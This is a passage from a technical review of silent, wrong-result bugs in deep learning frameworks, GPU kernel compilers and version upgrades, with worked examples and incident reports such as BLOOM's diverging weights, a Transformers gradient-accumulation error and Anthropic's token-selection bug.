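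In *Characterizing Real-World Bugs in Tile Programs for Automated Bug Detection*, Rathnasuriya, Song and colleagues (2026) studied 301 bugs in compilers for kernels that process data in blocks, or tiles. The bugs come from eight projects, including Triton, the language in which torch.compile generates GPU kernels. They classify 109 bugs (36.2%) as correctness issues, in which the kernel ran to completion but gave an incorrect result. Only 23 of these are labelled "silent wrong result". Another 55 are "numeric pathologies", and the rest include results that break an operator's rules or vary between runs.

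The 36.6% and 36.2% figures are close only by coincidence, because the two studies count different sets of bugs. Rathnasuriya and colleagues include 143 crashes during compilation. Without those, correctness bugs make up 109 of 158, or 69%. Their sample is confirmed compiler bugs with documented fixes, whereas Gao and colleagues include crashes caused by incompatible hardware and software. Either way, a kernel that compiles and runs is far from certain to be correct.

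In *Racer*, Vu and Tan (2026) looked for new bugs instead of reading old reports. Their tool, RACER, runs a kernel and a reference on symbols instead of numbers. For example, if the kernel computes (x + y)² and the reference computes x² + 2xy + y², the difference simplifies to zero, so the two are equivalent for every input. RACER checked 2,408 kernels from 41 repositories and exposed 82 bugs, six of which needed manual inspection. Seventy-six of the bugs were new, and maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of those.

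Vu and Tan estimate that ordinary differential testing could catch at most 47 of the 82 bugs, even if it tried every possible tensor value. They based this estimate on their judgement of each bug rather than on a test, and it covers only bugs that RACER can find. RACER treats floating-point numbers as exact, so it wouldn't flag a kernel that loses precision by adding in float16. It also did not run 499 of the kernels, in some cases because they used unsupported operations.

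Six of the 82 bugs stayed below the tolerance of ordinary tests. In one, a normalisation kernel in the FlagGems library stored

r = 1 / √(variance + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover the variance, the kernel should have computed 1/r² − ε, but it added ε instead. The result was too large by 2ε. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, that is an error of 0.00002. If the kernel mixes one tenth of this value into a running average, the average is off by 0.000002 after one step, well within PyTorch's default tolerance of about 0.000011.

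Vu and Tan warn that the error can compound over millions of training steps and make training fail. That seems unlikely, because a running average would settle 2ε above the true value instead of growing without limit. The bug would matter more for data with little variation. If the true variance is 0.00001, the recorded variance would eventually be 0.00003, three times as large.

### Races and out-of-bounds access

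A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and a race occurs when two of them use the same memory without proper coordination. Suppose a total is 10, and one thread adds 3 to it while another adds 4. If both read 10 before either writes, the total ends up as 13 or 14 instead of 17. The next run may give the right answer. Vu and Tan found four races, and Nvidia's memory checker reported none of them in their recorded runs.

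A kernel whose threads coordinate correctly can still start from the wrong value. One kernel in the Triton-distributed library used thread-safe additions to combine partial sums, but never set the total to zero first. New memory often happens to contain zeros during a test, but in a long-running program it may contain an old result, which the kernel then adds to the new one.

Out-of-bounds access usually happens at the end of a tensor, where the last block is only partly full. A gradient kernel in the flash-linear-attention library processed 4,096 elements per block and didn't stop at the end of the data. For a tensor with 64 elements, it wrote 64 correct values and then 4,032 more into the memory after it. A test that compared only the 64 values would pass even if the extra writes had changed another tensor.

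Gao and colleagues describe a related fault in FlashInfer, a library of kernels for serving language models. The kernel that picks the next token used the same variable for the input and output of a routine that needs them stored separately. Even when only one token had a nonzero probability, the kernel sometimes returned a number outside the model's vocabulary.

### Index overflow

A kernel that reads an entry in a table has to calculate where the entry is in memory, and a signed 32-bit integer can hold positions only up to 2,147,483,647. Consider a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which produces one score per vocabulary entry for each token in the batch. Counting from zero, the position of a score is

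batch token × 128,000 + vocabulary entry

| Batch token | Vocabulary entry | Correct position | Position in signed 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,777 | 27,647 | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 |
| 16,777 | 27,648 | 2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 |
| 33,554 | 55,296 | 4,294,967,296 | 0 |

The overflow starts at the 16,778th token, and a training batch can realistically be that large. The negative position in the second row is far outside the table and will often crash the program. Rathnasuriya and colleagues describe a Triton bug of this kind in which the kernel stopped with an illegal memory access. But if the kernel skips positions outside the table, it will leave that score uncomputed without an error. In the third row, the kernel would use the first score in the table, which is a valid number in the wrong place.

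An attention kernel in xFormers, another library that Gao and colleagues studied, stored the number of remaining columns in a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. If 40,000 columns remained, the value would overflow to −25,536, and the kernel would treat every column as invalid. Attention returned NaNs, and an image generator that used it could produce black images.

Few automatic tests reach these sizes. The fuzzer in *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* limits tensors to four dimensions of at most 32 each, or 1,048,576 elements in total. This is about 1/2,048 of the number needed to overflow a signed 32-bit index. A simple protection is to refuse oversized inputs. Since version 9.23.1, cuDNN has refused some convolution gradients with very large filters, which previously failed during execution.

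### Machine-generated kernels

Language models now write kernels too, and a kernel can score well without being correct in general. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that none of five systems for generating or scoring such kernels varied the tensor shape or number format when checking correctness. Suppose a generated kernel works in blocks of 128 and doesn't check for the end of the tensor. It would pass a test with 1,024 elements, which fill exactly eight blocks, but with 1,000 elements it would run 24 positions past the end.

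The scoring programs can be wrong as well. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) identifies ten measurement errors in 19 experiments, and each error led to a confident but false conclusion. In one, the researchers forgot to set a random seed, so the generated model and its reference had different weights. Another made three correct convolutions look wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. The researchers exposed four of the ten errors by taking a handwritten kernel that they knew worked and running it through the whole process. Failure rates for generated kernels are hard to trust without such a control.

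### What an open kernel reveals that a closed one doesn't

Anyone can read the faulty line behind the xFormers bug, work out which text lengths it affects, and see that the fix came with tests for oversized inputs. They can also use the project's history to find when the mistake entered the code. For the attention bug in cuDNN, Nvidia gives the conditions but not the block size, so users can't calculate which text lengths were affected. They can run a failing example on older versions to find when the bug appeared, but the answer may hold only for their GPU. RACER needs a kernel's PTX code, the lowest-level instructions that Nvidia documents publicly, so it can't check kernels available only as machine code.

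A fix note is strong evidence that a bug existed, since Nvidia has no reason to invent one, but it is weaker evidence that the surrounding code is now correct. After fixing two wrong-result bugs in engine 11 in cuDNN 9.23.0, Nvidia fixed another in 9.24.0. The notes for 9.24.0 also listed the batch-size bug for the first time.

The absence of a note doesn't show that the code is correct, because it may contain an error that nobody has noticed, or one that Nvidia knows about but has not yet published. The length of the notes is also a poor measure of quality, because a vendor that tests and discloses more will have longer notes.

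## Experiments and records on version upgrades

Installing a new release can change a program's results even if nobody has edited the program. *Who Broke Me?* (2026), a paper on repairing software after upgrades, uses the term "behavioral breaking change" for an upgrade that leaves a library's interface intact but alters its behaviour. In its JavaScript example, a function went from returning three random items to returning one. The resulting test failures showed only the test file, not the library. A deep learning program may not fail a test at all, because the new output is often a slightly different tensor.

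### Four reasons for a changed result

- The new release contains a new bug. For example, repeated Keras evaluation calls used far more memory in TensorFlow 2.0 than in TensorFlow 1.x.
- The new release fixes an old bug. Correcting the Keras loss bug raises the mean loss in the three-item example from 9.5 to about 9.67.
- The developers have changed a default, the setting that applies when the user doesn't choose one. Both releases work as designed.
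- The new release does the same arithmetic in a different order. The rounding then differs, as in the earlier example of adding two ones to 16,777,216, but neither result is a bug.

All four can be silent. Developers can't announce a bug they don't know about. For rounding, PyTorch gives only a general warning that results may differ between releases and even individual commits. Release notes often list fixes and changed defaults, but users have to work out which entries affect their own programs.

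Under semantic versioning, a release that breaks existing programs raises the first version number (from 1.9 to 2.0, for instance), and smaller version changes are meant to be safe. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, concludes that these smaller changes routinely break programs too. It also finds that detection tools are accurate for interface changes but cover few changes in behaviour, and that general-purpose tools don't address silent drift in machine learning libraries.

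CleverHans, a library for testing models against inputs designed to fool them, adopted a stricter rule. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the library's developers raise the first number in the version whenever a bug fix changes a reported benchmark result. Researchers can then tell which published scores are comparable.

### Cross-version testing

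Cross-version testing is differential testing with two releases of the same software:

1. Save the model's weights, a batch of inputs and any random numbers the program needs.
2. Install the two releases separately on the same machine.
3. Load the saved data in both, run one training step, and record the outputs, the gradients and the updated weights.
4. Repeat the step a few times in each release to see how much the results vary without an upgrade.
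5. Compare the releases, allowing for that variation and for rounding.

Setting the same random seed in both releases may not make their outputs match. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a TensorFlow upgrade that changed the probability distribution an operation used, so the same code gave different output.

When the results differ, the tester can restore the old defaults one at a time to see whether the difference disappears. Running both releases in float64 helps show whether rounding is the cause, because float64 keeps 29 more binary digits than float32 and typically makes rounding differences hundreds of millions of times smaller. If one release computes a gradient of 0.4 and the other 0.8 in both formats, rounding is not the cause. But if the difference vanishes in float64, the cause could still be a bug in a kernel that runs only in float32.

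The comparison doesn't show which release is right. A central difference of 0.4 would point to a bug in the second release, but for many operators someone has to work out the correct answer by hand.

Cross-version testing, like other differential testing, can't detect a bug that both versions share. If both releases contain TensorFlow's faulty mean pairwise squared error, the test passes. *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (2026) points out the same weakness in tests that compare a CPU with a GPU. The paper's fuzzer, XAMT, instead compares functions that serve the same purpose in different libraries. It matched 2,563 functions from seven libraries, including PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX.

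A single test run can also miss a change in how GPU operations are synchronized. GPUs process operations in queues called streams, and operations in different streams can run at the same time. According to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics*, versions 1.9 and earlier made the default stream wait for gradients computed in other streams, so a program could safely use them there. In later versions, the program has to request the wait itself. An old program that doesn't may read a gradient before the GPU has finished computing it, but the test will pass if the GPU happens to finish in time.

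### Retraining on different versions

Another approach is to retrain the whole model on each version and compare the accuracy. This includes effects that build up over many training steps, but accuracy varies between runs even on the same version, so a small effect is hard to detect.

Suppose the accuracy of identical runs has a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a researcher trains five models on each release. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

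√(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.63 percentage points

The averages would have to differ by about 1.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bug that lowers the average by half a point, the researcher would need about 63 runs on each release. Comparing a single training step from the same starting weights takes far less compute and is usually much more sensitive.

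Hardware also complicates the comparison, because people often replace it when they upgrade their software. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) ran three deep learning experiments five times on each combination of 13 hardware and four software environments, for 780 results in total. This design can separate the effects of hardware and software. But software environments can differ in more than the framework version, so a software effect isn't necessarily an effect of upgrading the framework.

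### Changed defaults and incompatible interfaces

Montandon, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 Data Science Libraries*, found 93 changed default arguments in three Python libraries: 77 in scikit-learn, which provides traditional machine learning methods, 11 in the data analysis library pandas and 5 in NumPy. They judged that 67 of the 93 could change a program's behaviour. The others affected only things like appearance or speed.

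Their main example is SVC, a classifier in scikit-learn. They trained it to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with the same script and the same random seed on two versions. Accuracy was 0.05 in version 0.21, about the same as random guessing, and 0.82 in version 0.22.

The cause was a setting called gamma (γ). SVC's default measure of similarity between two examples is

exp(−γ × squared distance)

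The old default for γ was 1 divided by the number of features, and the new one also divides by the variance of the data. If posts are described by 100,000 word frequencies and each post is scaled to length 1, the variance is about 1/100,000, so the old γ is 0.00001 and the new one is about 1. Two posts with no words in common have a squared distance of 2. Their similarity is 0.99998 with the old default, almost the same as for two identical posts, and about 0.14 with the new one. Someone who improved their data and upgraded scikit-learn on the same day could easily attribute the 77-point gain to the data.

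Montandon and colleagues found that 35% of the scikit-learn programs they examined were vulnerable to at least one changed default, compared with 21% for pandas and 0.13% for NumPy. These figures measure exposure, not how many programs gave different results. The researchers found all 93 changed defaults by searching the documentation for notes about changes, so the study cannot show what share of changed defaults developers document.

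Changes to interfaces are easier to notice. *Repairing Deep Neural Networks* counted between 39 and 175 removed, renamed or reconfigured operations in each TensorFlow release from 1.11 to 1.14, and 2,185 in the 2.0 beta. A program that calls a removed operation normally stops with an error, but one that calls a reconfigured operation may keep running and produce a different result.

Frameworks can also break when another library changes, or when developers change one part of a framework without updating the rest. Chen and colleagues call this API incompatibility, and it caused 29 of the 1,000 framework bugs they studied. Of these, 21 involved an outside library and eight were within the framework. The symptoms were mostly obvious, with 17 crashes, seven build failures and one case of poor performance. Only four bugs (14%) led to incorrect functionality, compared with 24.3% of the whole sample.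 Upgrades can also introduce bugs that this count leaves out, such as a new mistake in a formula, which would fall under a different cause.

### TF32 in PyTorch

TensorFloat-32, or TF32, is a faster but less precise way to multiply matrices on Nvidia GPUs from the Ampere generation onwards. PyTorch's documentation gives these defaults for float32 tensors:

| PyTorch version | Matrix multiplication | Convolution |
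|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 1.11 | TF32 on | TF32 on |
| 1.12 and later | TF32 off | TF32 on |

A float32 number has 23 bits for its fraction, and TF32 uses only 10 of them. The next number above 1 is therefore 1 + 2⁻²³ in float32 but 1 + 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1.00098, in TF32. The number 1 + 2⁻¹², about 1.00024, is a quarter of the way to that next TF32 value, so TF32 rounds it to 1. If a program multiplies it by 1 in TF32 and then subtracts 1, the result is 0 instead of 0.00024.

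The documentation is slightly inconsistent about how the GPU shortens a number. *CUDA semantics* describes rounding to 10 bits, whereas the *Numerical accuracy* page describes reading only the first 10 bits. Both methods turn 1 + 2⁻¹² into 1. But rounding would turn 1 + 3 × 2⁻¹² into about 1.00098, while reading only the first 10 bits would turn it into 1.

PyTorch gives a larger example, in which an Nvidia A100 multiplies two random matrices with 10,240 rows and columns:

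| | TF32 on | TF32 off |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.016 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Largest error | 0.1747 | 0.0031 |
| Largest error relative to the mean size of an entry | 0.22% | 0.0039% |

TF32 is about seven times faster than FP32 here, but its largest error is 56 times as big. Many neural networks train equally well either way, but *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, lists seven GitHub issues from confused users. Multiplying the one-by-one matrices 1.0 and 1.0001 gave 1, but multiplying the same numbers as vectors gave 1.0001. Some users found that results from a new GPU differed from those of their old GPU, their CPU and NumPy. The loss of precision also mattered for physics models that have to obey conservation laws.

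The confusion arose even though the developers had already documented the loss of accuracy. They had also loosened some of PyTorch's tests to accommodate TF32, so those tests can more easily miss a real bug that causes errors of similar size.

After consulting Nvidia, PyTorch's developers turned TF32 off for matrix multiplication. They left it on for convolutions because few, if any, complaints were about those. The release notes for version 1.12 (*pypi torch 1.12.0*) announce the change and warn that it may affect users of Ampere and later GPUs. Upgrading from 1.11 to 1.12 could therefore change a model's output on those GPUs even if neither version had a bug.

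Users can still overlook the setting. MONAI's *Precision and Accelerating*, a user guide for a medical-imaging framework, warns that TF32 can affect any operation that uses matrix multiplication on a GPU. In the forum thread *Influence of `torch.backends.cudnn.fp32_precision`*, a PyTorch 2.9 user printed a newer version of the setting for convolutions and got "none", which doesn't show whether TF32 is on. Setting the precision explicitly is safer than relying on the default.

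### Pinning a version or upgrading

Pinning, or installing the same version every time, keeps results comparable but also keeps that version's bugs. For example, a MacBook user who pinned PyTorch 2.3 would keep the Apple GPU bug that Simon described. However, a newer version could contain bugs that nobody has found yet.

Users who can work around known bugs may have good reason to stay on an old version. Suppose an old release has four known wrong-result bugs and six unknown ones. The new release fixes all four known bugs and happens to fix one unknown bug, but it adds three more. The total falls from ten to eight, so upgrading looks better. But if the user can avoid all four known bugs by changing settings, only six bugs in the old release can still affect the results. If the user can avoid only two, each release has eight. In practice, nobody knows how many unknown bugs a release has, and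 some bugs do far more damage than others.

Sometimes the workaround is a single line of code. In the forum thread *Matmul casting as float16 internally*, one person told a user with a precision problem that updating PyTorch was the only solution. Another said that TF32 might be the cause and that the user could turn it off in version 1.8 too.

A team that pins a version still has to read the notes for later releases, because some bugs, including most of the cuDNN ones described earlier, are not listed in the notes until they are fixed.

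Pinning PyTorch alone is also not enough. The same PyTorch 1.8 program can give different results on an Ampere GPU and an older one, and a new version of cuDNN can change the result of a convolution. Chen, Bi and colleagues found that indirect dependencies, the libraries that a program's own libraries rely on, are the largest single source of breaking changes that affect users. A team therefore also needs to record the GPU model, the driver and the exact versions of indirect dependencies, including cuDNN. Many programmers record much less. Montandon and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 14% of public Jupyter notebooks come with a file that lists the libraries they need.

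In a safety evaluation, it makes sense to keep framework and compiler versions fixed while comparing models and to upgrade between rounds of testing. When upgrading, the team can run a cross-version test on its own model and repeat the evaluation on the release it plans to deploy. If results from the two releases differ by more than rounding can explain, the team should find out which release is wrong before choosing one, because the bug may be in the old version.

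## Incident reports from real training runs and services

Some developers have published accounts of silent bugs that reached a real training run or a service with paying customers. These accounts prove that such bugs do harm in practice and show how the bugs got past ordinary monitoring. They don't establish how often this happens, because teams can report only the bugs they find, few publish even those, and nobody counts the runs that went well.

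### BLOOM's diverging weights

The BLOOM training run used 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs from March to July 2022, or about a million GPU-hours, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. A bug in DeepSpeed's optimiser for bfloat16 training made the model's weights diverge. *Training with Confidence* traces the bug to gradient clipping.

Tensor parallelism split BLOOM's large layers across GPUs, but each GPU kept a full copy of the small layer-normalisation weights. For these weights, the optimiser clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. If the gradient has a norm of 3 and the limit is 1, the first GPU divides the gradient by three, so a value of 0.3 for one weight becomes 0.1, while the other GPUs still use 0.3. With plain gradient descent, their copies of that weight move three times as far. When the norm is below 1, all the GPUs make the same update, but the earlier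 differences remain.

The loss looked normal throughout. Layer normalisation accounts for less than 1% of the weights, and each GPU kept using its own copy. The fault would have become obvious only when someone merged the GPUs' weights into a single model, either at the end of training or to change how the run was split. BLOOM's developers found it sooner, after ten days, while investigating another error. Ten days on 384 GPUs is about 92,000 GPU-hours, or 9% of the run, though the team repaired the weights instead of starting again.

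How long the repair took is uncertain. The paper gives nine days in one place and twelve in another, while the conference slides by Jiang and colleagues give four. Part of the work was a stopgap that averaged the copies every time the model ran. In a comment on the code, thomasw21 (2022) explains that the operation that added up the copies also overwrote the stored weight. If four GPUs each store a weight of 1, the first pass produces a sum of 4 and the correct average of 1, but each GPU now stores 4. On the next pass the sum is 16 and the average is 4. The engineers avoided this by copying the weight before adding.

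Jiang and colleagues reproduced the original bug in a small language model. Merging the diverged weights raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. One small model isn't enough to determine how much the bug would have harmed BLOOM, but the larger increase after 4,000 steps suggests that the bug would have done more harm if it had been found later.

### Gradient accumulation in Transformers

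When a batch doesn't fit in a GPU's memory, a program can split it into micro-batches, process them one after another, and add up the gradients before updating the weights. This technique, called gradient accumulation, should give the same update as processing the whole batch at once. In October 2024, Hugging Face fixed an error in its Transformers library that broke this equivalence and caused runs with and without accumulation to get different losses.

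The library averaged the loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results, although micro-batches can contain different numbers of tokens:

| Micro-batch | Tokens | Mean loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.0 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 1.0 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 1.4 | 14 |

The correct loss is 14/10 = 1.4, but averaging the two means gives (3.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 2.0. Every token should have a weight of 1/10, but each token in micro-batch A gets 1/4 and each token in B gets 1/16. A token in the short micro-batch therefore counts four times as much as one in the long micro-batch.

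The Keras loss bug involved the same arithmetic, but this error also affects the gradients. Adam can't cancel it, because the weights given to the tokens change from batch to batch.

The remedy is to add up the losses of all the tokens and divide once. In their work on Plumbline, Wen and colleagues specify that the divisor must be the number of tokens the model is learning to predict, counted across all micro-batches and all data-parallel GPUs. Plumbline recalculates the loss this way from the model's raw outputs, so it doesn't need a loss curve from a correct run.

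### Two cases involving torch.compile

The OLMo case is less well documented than its prominence suggests. Li and colleagues present it as a training run that failed to converge because of a compiler bug, but the PyTorch report they cite, issue 150516, is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evals are tests that developers run on a model during training.

These descriptions could refer to different kinds of harm. If the faulty code ran only during evaluation, it made the scores wrong but could have left the weights unharmed. It could have damaged the weights if it also ran during training. The case is good evidence that torch.compile changed the results of a serious language-model project, but weaker evidence that it ruined a training run.

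In the PyTorch forum thread *Model only converges when wrapped in `torch.compile`*, a user's model failed to learn in eager execution but learned once compiled. The user traced the problem to wrong gradients from torch.jit.script, an older PyTorch compiler that the model used for part of its code. The compiled model probably learned because torch.compile skipped torch.jit.script. Without torch.jit.script, the model worked in both modes.

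The user posted a small example that reproduced the wrong gradients, then stopped using torch.jit.script. Differential testing would have flagged this model, but a tester who assumed eager execution was correct would have blamed torch.compile.

### Newly released models at Amazon

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues used Plumbline to check five newly released language models in three training frameworks. They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. The models and training software were real, but the runs were trials meant to find faults before other teams started training, so the harm was mostly potential.

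At least 16 of the 32 silent problems occurred in runs that passed Plumbline's convergence checks, which test whether a whole run follows its recipe and trains stably. These checks were the first to find 21 of the 61 problems, but only one of the 21 was silent. Comparing individual parts of training with a trusted reference found 29 of the 32 silent problems first.

One silent problem arose while loading gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model contains experts, sub-networks that each process some of the tokens. The loading code swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 experts. For a small matrix, the effect would be

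[[1, 2], [3, 4]] → [[1, 3], [2, 4]]

The real matrices are also square, so they kept the right shape and no error appeared. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens, roughly this model's vocabulary size, would give a loss of only about 12.2. The loss then fell as training repaired some of the damage, and the run passed its convergence checks because they didn't compare the loss with an expected value. The coding agent that operates Plumbline found the fault by reading the loading code.

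In another case, rounding shows how training can lose most of its updates. The optimiser stored the weights in bfloat16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Adam's step is usually about the size of the learning rate, but neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so the new weight rounds back to the old one. Steps this small would change only weights smaller than about 0.002. In the sample that Wen and colleagues examined, 92% of the weights that should have changed stayed the same, while the loss looked normal.

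Other faults affected specific behaviour or appeared only after an interruption. GLM-5.3-Flash did not learn to end its replies because the training software left the end-of-reply token out of the loss. The optimiser's step count was also lost when a run of the same model resumed from a saved state, and the loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%. Without them, an engineer could have dismissed the 3.7% difference as ordinary variation.

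New models use layers and file formats that few people have tried to train with, so established models probably have fewer problems. Of the 61 causes, 27 were in software that the frameworks depend on, such as Megatron-LM. A team that tests only its chosen framework's code could miss these.

### Anthropic's token-selection bug

Silent bugs can also degrade a correctly trained model while it is serving users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025:

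| Fault | Start | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Fix deployed from 4 September |
| Server misconfiguration | 25 August | Unlikely tokens appeared, such as Thai characters in English replies | Rollback on 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next token could disappear | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

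The compiler bug was in XLA:TPU, which compiles programs for Google's TPU processors. In December 2024, Anthropic found that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround for this case.

Anthropic later traced the dropped tokens to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but XLA converted some operations to float32 for speed. Suppose one operation computes the highest probability as 0.401 in float32, and another then keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability is at least 0.401. The most probable token has a bfloat16 probability of about 0.4004, so even that token is dropped. Anthropic concluded that the mismatch was expected behaviour of a compiler setting that is on by default.

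In late August, Anthropic deployed new code that corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed a separate bug in approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens. Small errors among the least likely tokens were acceptable, but for some batch sizes and model configurations the operation returned completely wrong results. The workaround had hidden this bug for about eight months.

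The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before and after top-k, and even on whether debugging tools were on. In Du and colleagues' terms, this is a clear Mandelbug. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a test there would have passed.

Users began complaining about lower quality in early August, before the compiler bug was active, and Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the routing error more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The complaints seemed to contradict each other because the three faults affected different models and platforms.

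Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A wrong token may make a sentence clumsy but leave the final answer correct, so a benchmark that scores only the answer would show no change. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Anthropic rolled back the token-selection code for Claude Haiku 3.5 after nine or ten days. It did the same for Claude Opus 3 about eight days later, when it noticed user reports that matched the bug. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced on 12 September that the bug had affected Opus 3. Anthropic also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4, although it couldn't reproduce the bug there. Anthropic gives percentages for the routing error but not for the compiler bug, so the number of replies the compiler bug affected is unknown.

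As a lasting fix, Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some more operations to float32. It also began working with the XLA team on the compiler. Other users of approximate top-k on TPUs could have had the same bug without knowing it.

However, user complaints alone are weak evidence of a compiler bug. Anthropic traced similar complaints in 2026 to three changes in its products, including its programming tool Claude Code, and found no fault in the software that runs the models (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

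### TrainCheck

Jiang and colleagues presented TrainCheck at the OSDI conference in 2025 as a way to detect silent errors during training, rather than by chance or after the model turns out bad. They first collected 88 silent training errors with known causes. User code and frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operators and hardware for 12% each, compilers for 8%, and other causes for the rest. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so these shares may not hold for silent errors in general.

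TrainCheck learns rules from programs that appear to work correctly, such as official tutorials:

1. It runs each program and records function calls, changes to the model and optimiser, and context such as the training step and the GPU.
2. It proposes rules from five templates. One requires two values to stay equal, and another requires certain functions to run in a certain order.
3. It sorts the recorded examples into those that satisfy each rule and those that break it.
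4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups, and discards the rule if it can't find one.
5. It applies the remaining rules to a new training run and reports any violations.

For BLOOM, the proposed rule was that weights should match across GPUs. In the healthy run, only one example satisfied this rule for every 38 that broke it, because tensor parallelism gives most weights different values on different GPUs. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded the rule. TrainCheck instead found, from a run on two GPUs, that the rule holds when a weight isn't split.

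The researchers then reproduced 20 silent errors, including six from their collection of 88. TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the faulty code running. In the BLOOM reproduction, clipping began at the second step and TrainCheck reported the divergence at the third. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together caught only two of the 20, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning.

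The 90% detection rate doesn't apply to framework bugs in general, because the 20 errors include user mistakes and a faulty driver, and the researchers took the rules from official examples for the relevant libraries. With rules from five randomly chosen tutorials, the average detection rate for the 18 errors was 76%. TrainCheck can learn a rule only if one of its examples uses the relevant feature. One of the errors involved DeepSpeed's mixture-of-experts layers, which appeared in only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials.

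Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck for false alarms on 63 programs with no known bugs. The false-positive rate was below 2% with rules from five or six programs, and below 5% with rules from two or three. Six programs produce about 3,000 rules, so even if only 2% of them raised a false alarm, an engineer would have 60 to check. The researchers cut the list to 100 rules, which would raise two false alarms at the same rate. With 100 rules, TrainCheck typically slowed training by less than 2%, although very small models took up to 1.6 times as long.

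TrainCheck also helped diagnose six new bugs, and developers have confirmed all six and fixed three. The researchers found these bugs by investigating problems that users had reported but nobody had explained. Not all were strictly silent, since one ended in an error message and two made training hang.

In one of the six, a user of Hugging Face's Accelerate library found that a model stopped learning after a switch to distributed training. The user had created the optimiser before preparing the model for several GPUs. This step replaced the model's weights with new ones, but the optimiser was still set to update the old ones. TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the problem. The others were irrelevant, such as warnings that the model never used ReLU.

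TrainCheck can't inspect code compiled by torch.compile or kernels written in lower-level languages. It also stores a short fingerprint of each tensor instead of its values, so it can check whether two tensors are equal but not how much they differ. It would probably have missed the accumulation error in Transformers, because every function ran in the expected order and the GPUs' copies of the weights still matched.

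## Why issue trackers undercount silent bugs

The BLOOM bug is public knowledge because engineers noticed it, traced it to DeepSpeed and published an account. The bugs in issue-tracker studies have come through a similar chain of events, which usually has eight steps:

1. A user's program triggers the bug.
2. The user notices that something is wrong.
3. The user blames the framework or compiler, not their own code.
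4. The user reports it.
5. Someone reproduces it.
6. A developer confirms that it is a bug.
7. A developer fixes it.
8. Researchers include it in their sample.

A crash is hard to miss, and its error message often helps with the steps that follow. A silent bug can fail to reach the issue tracker at any of these steps.

### What the frameworks' own tests let through

Developers fix many bugs before users see them, and their tests are better at catching crashes than wrong numbers. Jia, Zhong and Huang measured this in *The Unit Test Quality of Deep Learning Libraries* by planting bugs in TensorFlow, Keras and Theano, an older framework. They used a tool to make small changes to the Python code, such as replacing a plus with a minus or adding 1 to a number, and then ran each library's unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately. The tool changed only lines that the tests execute.

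| Library | Caught in the file under test | Of these, caught by an assertion | Caught in other files it calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theano | 340 of 531 (64.0%) | 112 (32.9%) | 119 of 325 (36.6%) |
| TensorFlow | 346 of 525 (65.9%) | 111 (32.1%) | 110 of 255 (43.1%) |
| Keras | 354 of 560 (63.2%) | 88 (24.9%) | 136 of 318 (42.8%) |

An assertion is a line that checks whether a result is as expected. Most of the bugs that the tests caught crashed the test before they could fail an assertion. Excluding crashes and a few hangs, assertions caught only 37% of the remaining bugs in Theano's tested files, 38% in TensorFlow's and 30% in Keras's. Silent bugs are therefore likely to make up a larger share of the bugs that get past testing and reach users than of the bugs that developers originally wrote.

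The last column probably makes the tests look worse than they are. One planted bug made Keras's mean squared error add the prediction and the target instead of subtracting them. If both are 3, the loss should be 0, but the faulty formula gives 36, and training would push each prediction towards the negative of its target. Tests that used the loss only indirectly missed the bug because they checked the type and shape of the output but not its value. But the paper also includes a direct test of this loss, which expects 49.5. The faulty formula gives about 100.2 on the same inputs, so that test should catch the bug. The low rates seem to describe tests of other files, not the whole test suite.

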